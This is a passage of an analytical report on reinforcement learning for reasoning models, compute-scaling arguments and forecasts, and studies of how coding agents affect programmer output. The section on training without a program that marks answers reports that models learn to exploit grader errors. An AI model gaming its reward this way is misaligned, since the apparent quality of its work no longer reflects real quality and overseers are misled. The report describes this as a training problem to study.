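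Several experiments have compared the two approaches at the same number of tokens, with conflicting results. In *L1* (2025), which used reinforcement learning to control how long models reason, voting was almost always worse than a longer chain. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested Google's Gemma 3 on tasks with many dependent steps, where voting helped only slightly and a written chain helped a lot. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) found that one long chain has an exponential advantage over voting among short ones on certain problems about whether points in a network are connected, which require following links in sequence.

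By contrast, *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that telling models to wait and think more could lower accuracy, while parallel attempts maintained or raised it. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) asked two models to revise their answers up to 40 times. For the same number of tokens, separate attempts produced at least one correct answer on considerably more problems than repeated revision did.

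The negative results come from models forced to continue past the point where they would have stopped, whereas *L1* trained its models to reason at different lengths. That difference probably explains much of the conflict, but *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes gains from forcing a model to continue by blocking the marker that ends its reasoning and adding the word "Wait". The safest conclusion is that longer reasoning helps when the problem has many dependent steps and training has taught the model how to use the extra length.

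### o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero on competition mathematics

The key early results came from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-question exam for strong high-school students. OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and compared it with GPT-4o, its main model at the time. DeepSeek released the preprint *DeepSeek-R1* in January 2025. The figures below for DeepSeek's model come from the version Guo and colleagues published in *Nature* that September.

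| Model, on AIME 2024 | One attempt | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% (64 attempts) |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% (64 attempts) |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% (64 attempts) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero at the start of training | 15.6% | |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero at its best | 77.9% | 86.7% (16 attempts) |

Choosing GPT-4o's answer by a vote over 64 attempts raised its score by only four points, so extra sampling alone could not have produced o1's result. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy rose smoothly with the logarithm of compute, both for reinforcement learning and for thinking time. Its score reached 93% when a separate scoring model ranked 1,000 attempts at each problem.

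DeepSeek's experiment is the better evidence about cause. OpenAI compared two different models without disclosing how they were related, and ran o1 at its maximum thinking setting. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek tested the same model throughout its training and did not reward length or style. Its responses still grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. At step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy and length both jumped, with each gain reinforcing the other.

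DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The company made the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, by adding thousands of example solutions in a conversational style and more rounds of training. R1 scored 79.8% on the exam, so most of its mathematical ability was already present in R1-Zero.

The gains were uneven. On a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, o1 scored 65% in chemistry, compared with 40% for GPT-4o, but on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the score improved from 88% to 91%. On some language tasks, OpenAI's human raters did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o. o1 also got only modest scores on ARC Prize's benchmark of abstract puzzles, and ARC Prize asked why it did so much worse there than in mathematics.

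These numbers are now out of date. In 2024, OpenAI already considered two older maths benchmarks too easy to separate the best models, and AIME has since become too easy as well. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026, about 20 points above o1. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, a small model that Alibaba released in April 2026, scored 145, roughly level with o1.

*o1* (2024), a reference page about the model, quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown, who wrote on launch day that o1 "thinks for seconds" but that OpenAI wanted later versions to think for "hours, days, even weeks". He also asked what people would pay for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

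### From exam questions to long tasks

An exam question needs one answer, whereas an agent works in a loop. It reads the task and everything that has happened so far, takes an action such as running a command or a search, and uses the result to decide what to do next. Some tasks require this loop. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the nationality of a film's director. The agent has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality, so trying a single search many times won't help.

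The training method hardly changes. An attempt is now a whole sequence of actions, and it is checked at the end, for instance by running the finished program against its tests. A model whose first fix breaks the program still gets the full reward if it reads the error message and repairs the damage, but gets nothing if it declares success too early. Training therefore favours models that notice and correct their mistakes, without anyone having to demonstrate how.

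Correcting errors can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can complete. If a model makes errors on 1% of a task's steps but corrects nine out of ten of them, only 0.1% of steps remain wrong. If the steps are independent, the model can then complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

The training tasks have to be long as well. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate maths skills and found that they learned each one but usually failed when a problem required two together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks carried over to individual skills better than training on individual skills carried over to combined tasks. For an agent, the equivalent of a combined task is a complete piece of work in which each tool's output determines the next step.

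DeepSeek-R1 had little training of this kind. It couldn't use tools, and it scored only slightly better than DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier model, on software-engineering tests. Guo and colleagues attributed the small gains to the time it takes to evaluate software-engineering work, which slows training, and expected later versions to solve the problem.

Developers have since extended reinforcement learning to software engineering. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) calls it the main driver of recent progress in reasoning and coding models. METR's latest tests found that the best models can now finish checkable tasks that take a person about a working week. The leading laboratories publish few details of how they train their agents, so nobody outside them can say how much of the longer time horizon comes from reinforcement learning with tools and how much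 from better pretraining.

### Which gains happen once and which can continue

A developer can introduce reasoning only once, so that step should produce a one-time jump in capability. Two pairs of models in Epoch AI's data allow a rough measurement of the jump, because the models in each pair share the same pretraining. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.7 less than a month later, a gain of 6.6 points. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of its Qwen3-235B model on the same day. The version that writes out long reasoning scored 144.8 and the version that answers directly scored 139.0, a gap of 5.8 points. The 90% intervals don't overlap in either pair.

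Both gaps are close to the jump of almost five points between Epoch AI's trend lines, and equal about a year of progress at the rate of non-reasoning models. They don't perfectly isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models in each pair also differ in other parts of their later training.

A lasting change in the rate of progress requires an input that developers can keep increasing. OpenAI's charts for o1 suggest two such inputs, the compute used for reinforcement learning and the compute the model uses to think before answering. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase brought a similar gain. If a tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute added five index points, a laboratory that multiplied this compute by ten every year would gain five points a year on top of its other improvements, while a laboratory that multiplied it by 1.5 every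 year would gain less than one point.

Progress stays on the steeper slope only while laboratories keep multiplying the compute behind it. A laboratory can quickly multiply a small reinforcement-learning budget, but once that budget takes up a large share of its total training compute, it can grow only as fast as the total. Several years of rapid progress could therefore turn out to be a single large jump in capability spread over time. Thinking time has a different constraint, because the developer or customer pays for it with every answer. Progress also depends on the supply of training tasks, since longer, more varied tasks can teach skills that more compute on the old ones would not.

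The timing fits this account, but it can't show which input mattered most, because all the inputs began to grow within the same few months. Epoch AI also notes that the three measures that sped up focus on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Progress may therefore have sped up less in other kinds of work.

### Does reinforcement learning create abilities or bring out latent ones?

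If reinforcement learning only makes a model better at using what it learned in pretraining, the gains should run out once the model can reliably do everything it could already do occasionally. The gains can go further if reinforcement learning can also build new abilities.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for the narrower view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a model with success rate p on a problem, the expected value is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A base model that succeeds on 1% of attempts therefore has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts.

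Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when k, the number of attempts allowed per problem, was small. As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then solved more, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine points higher than its trained version at k = 128. In another experiment, training raised the single-attempt success rate from 26% to 43%, but reduced the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made good solutions more frequent without adding new ones, and had lost some rare ones. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did widen the range of problems solved.

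Wen and colleagues object that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. This is a serious problem on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. When Wen and colleagues counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every k up to 1,024.

The objection doesn't refute the original result. Yue and colleagues had read the solutions to some of the hardest problems, and the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems in one set and 5 of 6 in another. They also found the same pattern in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is very hard. Wen and colleagues relied on a small language model to judge the reasoning, although they checked its reliability by hand.

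Experiments with artificial tasks are easier to interpret because the researchers know exactly what the model was trained on. Krishnamurthy and colleagues taught small models to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, backwards or both, then applied reinforcement learning on longer puzzles. Models taught one method levelled off at 50% to 60%. Reinforcement learning produced no new methods, but the model taught both learned which one suited each puzzle and reached at least 95%.

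*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) found the opposite. In pretraining, a model learned to simplify strings of letters one rule at a time, for example "ae" to "c" and then "bc" to "a". The researchers then gave it problems too long to finish that way within the permitted number of tokens. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it solved such problems reliably within 16 attempts, using shortcuts such as going straight from "bae" to "a". It reused these shortcuts on new problems, and most of them were valid combinations of the old rules.

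The difference in design may explain the disagreement. In the arithmetic puzzles the old methods still worked, so a model could get the reward by choosing between them. Those methods could not solve the string problems, so the model was rewarded only for finding a new procedure, though one built from rules it had already learned.

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested when reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities beyond what it learned in pretraining. They pretrained very small models on problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning never raised pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts, on problems of that length. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the models had mastered, raised pass@128 on those and on longer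 problems. It carried skills over to a new setting when examples from that setting made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not when they made up 0.1%.

This agrees with the arithmetic of GRPO, in which a problem the model never solves gives no signal. Cai and colleagues got around this by adding a few worked solutions from a stronger model before each round of training. Their method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Because the new ideas came from a stronger model, the result also supports Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation.

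Yue and colleagues had suggested that interaction with an environment might lead to a different result, and Zhai and colleagues tested this with an agent that could search for information. They allowed 64 attempts at each of 100 questions that required two searches in sequence. The agent trained with reinforcement learning solved five questions that the base model never did, and failed on one that the base model solved. This is weak evidence, because a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time if training made no difference and each change were equally likely to go either way. On maths problems without the search tool, where they expected no effect, three problems changed in each direction. The evidence that reinforcement learning did better than imitation is stronger. The reinforcement-learning agent solved nine questions that an agent trained to copy expert searches on the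 same data did not, and failed on only one that the imitation agent solved.

Most of these experiments used far smaller models and much shorter training than is typical at the frontier. On the evidence so far, reinforcement learning can combine skills into procedures that the base model practically never produces, but only if the base model already has those skills and the training problems are of the right difficulty. Pretraining therefore still limits what reinforcement learning can achieve.

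The distinction between new and latent abilities matters less to the rate of progress as tasks get longer. Suppose a base model gets each step of a 20-step task right half the time. It will complete the whole task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its reliability to 95% per step, it will succeed 36% of the time. The base model could already do every step, but the trained model can do work that no practical amount of sampling would have produced before.

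## Whether gains from reinforcement learning can continue

The speed-up that began in 2024 may be temporary if it came from multiplying the small amount of compute used for reinforcement learning, because that amount can't grow faster than total training compute for long. How much this matters depends on how much each further increase improves the models, and on whether developers can extend reinforcement learning to tasks that a program can't grade.

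### Growth from a low base

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) puts the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* (2025) estimates about 20% for the finished R1, which cost only about $1 million. Leading laboratories often spend tens of millions of dollars on pretraining one model, according to Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models*. OpenAI used ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, and released o3 four months after o1.

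Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes 1, about 1% of the total. Multiplying only the reinforcement learning by ten, again and again, gives:

| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 1.09-fold |
| 100 | 200 | 1.8-fold |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5-fold |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 9.2-fold |

The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds little to the total cost of training, while the last multiplies that cost by nearly ten. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord uses this arithmetic to argue that the cheap gains were about to end.

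Reinforcement learning compute can't keep growing this fast for long. Tenfold growth every four months is a thousandfold a year, whereas Epoch AI estimated that total training compute grew about fourfold a year. If reinforcement learning started at 1% of the training compute budget, it would take up 6% after four months and 40% after eight, and after a year it would need two and a half times the entire budget. Once it used the whole budget, it could grow only about fourfold a year. At five index points for each tenfold increase, its yearly contribution would then drop from 15 points to 3.

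Some developers have already reached this stage. Ord reports that xAI's launch chart for Grok 4, in July 2025, showed about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. *Introducing Composer 1.5*, from the coding-tool company Cursor, reports that Cursor scaled reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same base model, until post-training used more compute than pretraining had, and that scores on its internal coding benchmark kept climbing. Gains can therefore continue when reinforcement learning takes a large share of the budget, but each further gain is expensive. Developers may run short of money sooner than FLOP counts suggest, because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning achieves 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15% to 35% for pretraining.

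The argument assumes that compute drove most of the improvement. Epoch AI raised the possibility that better data and algorithms contributed more, in which case progress could stay fast after compute growth slowed.

### What each increase in compute buys

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how success on held-out maths problems rises with reinforcement learning. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

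R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)ᴮ).

C is the compute used, R₀ is the success rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the rate would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs.

When B is 1, the model has made 9% of its possible gain at a tenth of C_mid, 50% at C_mid, 91% at ten times C_mid and 99% at a hundred times. The first two tenfold increases each add 41 percentage points, and the third adds 8. Someone who had seen only the first two would reasonably draw a straight line on a logarithmic chart and expect the third to add another 41.

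In the longest experiment, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on a model with 8 billion parameters, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. But each curve describes one model trained on one set of problems, and changing the setup can move the ceiling. In an early version of their method, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer responses and larger batches also raised it, and a much larger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

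Not all of these effects were robust. When Khatri and colleagues removed one component at a time from their finished method, the ceiling hardly changed, and the removals mostly affected speed. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It says that data, the quality of the checker and the model's architecture can change the ceiling, while choices about the training algorithm mostly affect how fast a model approaches it. Ceilings also differ by subject. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that some tasks soon reach a stable limit set by model size, whereas the limit in maths has kept rising.

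Results from 2026 make it harder to say where any ceiling lies. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both an S-curve and a straight line on a logarithmic scale to two training runs, then continued the runs to nearly twice the compute. The two fits were almost indistinguishable before the continuation, but afterwards a model training only on maths stayed closer to the straight line, while one training on maths and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied small language models trained on chess. They fitted straight lines rather than S-curves because most of their runs were too short to identify a ceiling.

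Larger developers report long training runs in which performance rose in line with the logarithm of training. *MAI-Thinking-1* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes this over thousands of steps on a model with about a trillion parameters. *Introducing Muse Spark* (Meta, 2026) reports it both for single attempts and for the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts. These runs are good evidence against an early ceiling, but they don't refute the low-base argument, because a developer must still keep multiplying compute to maintain the pace.

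Better pretraining is one way to get more from each multiplication of reinforcement learning compute. Shen and colleagues found that models pretrained on more data improved faster during reinforcement learning, and a smaller test on maths text showed the same pattern. Sasha Rush, a researcher at Cursor, also reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lower pretraining loss led to better results after reinforcement learning. In the chess experiments, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose with the total budget, from 5% to 32% for the smallest model in that comparison. If anything similar holds for frontier models, laboratories should stop increasing the share well before it reaches 100% and then increase both kinds of training together. The models tested were too small to assume that the exact percentages apply to frontier models.

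### Ord's efficiency argument

Ord thinks reinforcement learning gives poor returns even before it reaches a ceiling. OpenAI's launch charts for o1 have no numbers on their compute axes, but he judged that each covers about a hundredfold range. Over that range, more reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the AIME maths exam from about 33% to 66%, while more thinking time raised it from about 20% to 80%. The slope for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, so matching a 100-fold increase in thinking time takes about a 10,000-fold increase in training. A later OpenAI chart fits this, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training.

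He extends the estimate to a whole GPT generation. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before. Earlier research suggests that a 1,000-fold increase in inference, or three tenfold increases, would give the same improvement. By his estimate, reinforcement learning would need twice as many tenfold increases, which is a millionfold increase.

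Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that this draws a lot from a few points on unlabelled charts, and that better algorithms have probably improved the slope since. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, their method climbed more than twice as steeply as GRPO, the method DeepSeek used. Doubling the slope would close the gap that Ord found between training and thinking time. But the comparison used far smaller runs than o1's, and a steeper climb also reaches its ceiling sooner. The millionfold figure is best treated as a rough estimate for 2024 methods.

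In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord also proposes an explanation for the poor returns. Late in pretraining, each token of text gives a model about 3 bits of new information. A pass-or-fail reward gives at most 1 bit for a whole attempt. If the attempt takes 10,000 tokens, that is 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than pretraining. If it takes a million tokens, it is 3 million times less. The reward gives a full bit only when the model's success rate is 50%. At a success rate of 1%, the result is so predictable that it carries only 0.08 bits.

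A constant penalty of this kind would not make returns diminish. If reinforcement learning always needed 30,000 times as much compute as some ideal method, its curve would sit further to the right on a logarithmic chart but have the same slope. The argument is stronger when the penalty grows, as it does when developers move from exam questions to tasks that take hours or weeks.

The bits also differ in usefulness. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) points out that a reward contains little information but all of it concerns success, whereas a model copying a worked solution also has to learn wording that doesn't affect the result. Ord similarly concedes that much of the internet text used in pretraining is of little use, and that partial credit or other richer feedback could help reinforcement learning. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*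 (2026) tried written critiques of failed attempts and needed less than half as many training steps, which is a useful saving but tiny compared with a factor of thousands.

### The cost of longer reasoning

Ord estimates that most of the gain in the first reasoning models came from letting them write chains of thought about 30 times as long. If later gains also come from longer chains, progress could stall because answers become too expensive.

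Epoch AI agrees that new abilities often start out expensive, but estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score around 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the total cost. Benchmark scores may overstate the abilities of the smaller models behind such savings, which tend to be less reliable in other work.

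Ryan Greenblatt makes a different objection in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. A model will use more tokens on a ten-hour job than on a one-hour job, just as a person would charge for more hours. Rising costs threaten progress only if they rise as a fraction of what a person would charge. Greenblatt suspects that this fraction mostly didn't rise in 2025, but that is a judgment, since his charts use invented data to illustrate the idea.

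### Forecasts of a slowdown

These arguments led to testable forecasts. In August 2025, Greenblatt calculated that METR's time horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run. He thought the data were consistent with a one-time bump when o3 came out, followed by progress closer to the old rate. He guessed that the doubling time would be about 170 days over the next two years.

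Another forecast followed METR's revised estimates in early 2026. It put the current doubling time at about 3.5 months and predicted that growth would slow during 2026, as reinforcement learning became a sizable part of compute spending, and return fully to the old seven-month doubling time in 2027. Epoch AI had also suggested in 2025 that progress might slow once reinforcement learning caught up with the compute frontier, perhaps within a year.

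But METR's estimate in November 2026 was still 3.6 months, and the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index was still rising at its post-2024 pace in June. The two main public measures therefore showed no slowdown by late 2026, and Greenblatt's guess was too low. However, METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, and a rate fitted over many releases changes little when growth has slowed only recently. Naam's figures for OpenAI's internal work do suggest slower growth, but they cover only four months. It is too early to judge the forecast for 2027.

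The compute arithmetic may still be right even though the forecast was wrong, because the forecasters also assumed that nothing else would sustain the gains once cheap scaling ended. More efficient training methods, stronger base models and AI's own contribution to research could each have sustained them, and public data can't separate their effects.

The gains would also remain if growth returned to its old rate. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months multiplies the time horizon by about 116, compared with 11 at the old rate of doubling every seven months. After the slowdown, models would stay about ten times above the old trend, or two years ahead of it.

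### Training on work that a program can't mark

Ord suspects that reinforcement learning makes models much better at the subjects a laboratory trains them on but little better at others. If gains in maths did spread to everything else, developers would need to train only on tasks with checkable answers. Cheng and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both got better at maths, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but did not produce a general improvement. Both models are small by frontier standards, but the result is a reason not to assume that gains in one subject will spread to others.

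Developers therefore need another source of reward. One is a grader, a language model that scores answers, often against written criteria. For a reply to a patient, the criteria might include asking about current medicines and naming the symptoms that need urgent care. Ten yes-or-no criteria can supply up to ten bits of feedback instead of one. The extra feedback would also ease Ord's information problem.

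Graders make mistakes, and models learn to exploit them during training, which is why DeepSeek used no such grader for R1-Zero's reasoning. Suppose a grader accepts every good answer and 5% of bad ones. If the model gives good answers half the time, 95% of the accepted answers are good. If it gives good answers only 1% of the time, just 17% are, and training mostly reinforces bad answers that the grader wrongly accepted. An error rate that is harmless on easy work can therefore ruin training on the hardest work, where the model has most to learn. Automatic checks don't remove every problem either. After using monitoring tools to diagnose problems in its own large training runs, Cursor warned in *Composer 2.5* of the "increasing care necessary for large scale RL".

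Other developers use human judgment more directly. Microsoft AI trained a specialist model for helpfulness and safety, using signals about human preferences and safety, and combined it with specialists in science and coding. It calls balancing the two aims a key technical challenge, since safety sometimes requires refusing a request that helpfulness requires fulfilling. There is no single correct answer for how much of each a reply should have. Meta worked with more than 1,000 physicians to prepare training data for health questions. It says this made answers more factual and comprehensive, but its announcement doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of other improvements in the model.

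Models can also learn from real use. Cursor puts versions of its Composer model into its product and trains them on users' interactions. Feedback from users covers qualities that a test suite misses, such as whether an edit was what the programmer wanted. But users can reward only what they notice, and a flaw may not show up for months.

Training on longer real tasks is closer to actual work and often produces a result that someone can check, but it is slow and expensive. With pass-or-fail rewards, sixteen attempts of a million tokens each yield at most 16 bits of information. Someone also has to build the training environments, and Epoch AI warned in 2025 that suitable problems might run out. Cursor has automated part of this by having earlier versions of Composer set up and verify coding environments for later ones. This increases the supply of programming tasks, where checks already exist,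 but helps less in fields such as management or research planning.

The best models improved modestly over the past year on METR's judgment tasks but remain weak at them. Nobody outside the laboratories can tell whether graders, human feedback or better pretraining produced the improvement.

A reliable reward for such work could be another turning point. Extending the acceleration beyond maths and programming to law, medicine or the choice of research questions would spread fast progress to much more of what people do. It could also bring back some of the early gains that took little compute, even though reinforcement learning as a whole no longer starts from a low base. On the S-curve with B at 1, if a subject has received ten times its C_mid, moving half of its compute to a new subject with the same curve would lower the old subject's result by about 8 percentage points of its possible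 gain and raise the new one's from nothing to 83%. Real subjects won't have identical curves, and with an unreliable grader the new subject's measured score could rise without the work getting any better.

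## What coding agents do to the output of programmers and researchers

Reinforcement learning on software tasks produced models that can write and test programs largely on their own, and AI laboratories now use these models to help build the next ones. Software is therefore the first place to look for evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. Estimates range from tasks taking a fifth longer with AI to engineers merging eight times as much code, in large part because the studies measure different things.

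### How a coding agent works

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it search, edit and run code. Programmers keep each project's code in a repository and record each small batch of changes as a commit. They offer finished changes to their colleagues as a pull request, which a reviewer accepts or sends back. An agent that fixes a bug goes through the same process:

1. A programmer describes the problem, often by assigning the agent an entry from the project's bug list.
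2. The agent searches the repository for the relevant code and plans a change.
3. It edits the files and runs the tests.
4. If a test fails, it reads the error message, changes the code and tries again.
5. It submits a pull request. A person reads the change and either asks for revisions or merges it into the project's main code.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes three generations of AI coding tools. Autocomplete, which GitHub Copilot made popular in 2022, suggests code as the programmer types. The agents of early 2025 edit several files and run tests while the programmer watches and approves the changes. From May 2025, agents could also work unsupervised on a remote computer and return a complete pull request. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way, so the last two generations now differ mainly in how closely the programmer supervises.

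Programmers who don't have to watch one agent can start another. METR (2026) examined 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. Six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52 main agents at a time, while the seventh averaged at least 2.3 and had the largest estimated time savings. Programmers could also leave agents alone for longer as models became able to finish longer tasks. Their job has moved from writing code to choosing tasks, giving directions and reviewing results. One employee quoted in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) hadn't written any code for about five months.

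### METR's two randomised trials

Randomly assigning who uses a tool is the cleanest way to test whether it saves time. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, did this with 96 Google engineers working on the same task. They estimated that AI features cut the time spent on it by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval.

However, a set task may not resemble a programmer's normal work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run for METR on real work. Sixteen programmers listed tasks that needed doing in large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, mostly using the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet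 when AI was allowed. Because they had defined the tasks beforehand, they couldn't appear more productive by writing longer code or splitting the work into more pieces.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

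Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five: the programmers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complicated, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. Programmers accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. These conditions don't apply to someone starting a small project or working in unfamiliar code, and the models used in the study are now far out of date.

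METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reports data from 57 programmers, 10 of them from the original group, on more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning programmers, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New programmers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

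Both later intervals include zero, so these results are compatible with no effect. The returning programmers provide the better comparison over time, but there are only ten of them, and their interval overlaps slightly with the original one.

METR considers the second trial unreliable and its estimates probably too low, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

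Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 5% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. The average saving is 27.5%. If the programmer leaves those three out of the trial, it will measure a saving of 5%. Randomising the remaining seven can't correct this, because the programmer chose which tasks to submit before they were randomised.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably kept more people away. Some participants didn't finish tasks they had to do without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent ran and then struggled to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks selection affected only a minority of programmers and tasks, which limits the bias, but that minority includes the heaviest users of AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models speed programmers up materially. That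 is probably true, but participants' comments and the direction of the bias support it better than the measured numbers do.

### A company that set out to double its output

Company records cover everyone who works there, so they avoid the problem of refusals. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer announced a target for engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year with the help of AI. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

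The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025. He and colleagues estimated how much of this increase came from AI by comparing the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change over the same months among developers whose use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% at first and reached 1.46 times its earlier level as developers used AI more. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026. He and colleagues therefore estimate that AI multiplied the company's output by between about 1.5 and 2.09.

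The true effect could be smaller than the lower figure. Two other statistical methods, designed for cases where people adopt a tool at different times, give average effects of only 14% and 18%, and neither estimate is clearly different from zero. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The company was also unusually well suited to AI, with no limits on spending and many new projects. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, where the gain could be due to chance. That is consistent with the slowdown METR measured on old, large projects.

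The extra pull requests seem to be substantive. Their median length grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes grew faster than the total. But the number of pull requests doesn't measure the value of the added code or what it cost. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold. AI spending per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold.

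Reviewers had trouble keeping up because the company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share covered by automated reviewers rose from 19% to 84%. The share of changes that programmers later reversed stayed flat, which is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but not against flaws that take longer to cause trouble.

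*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public AI research and development repositories from 224 organisations and finds that people review about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate for those with traceable AI use is typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", the review rate has fallen from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

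### Why the gain shrinks between code and finished product

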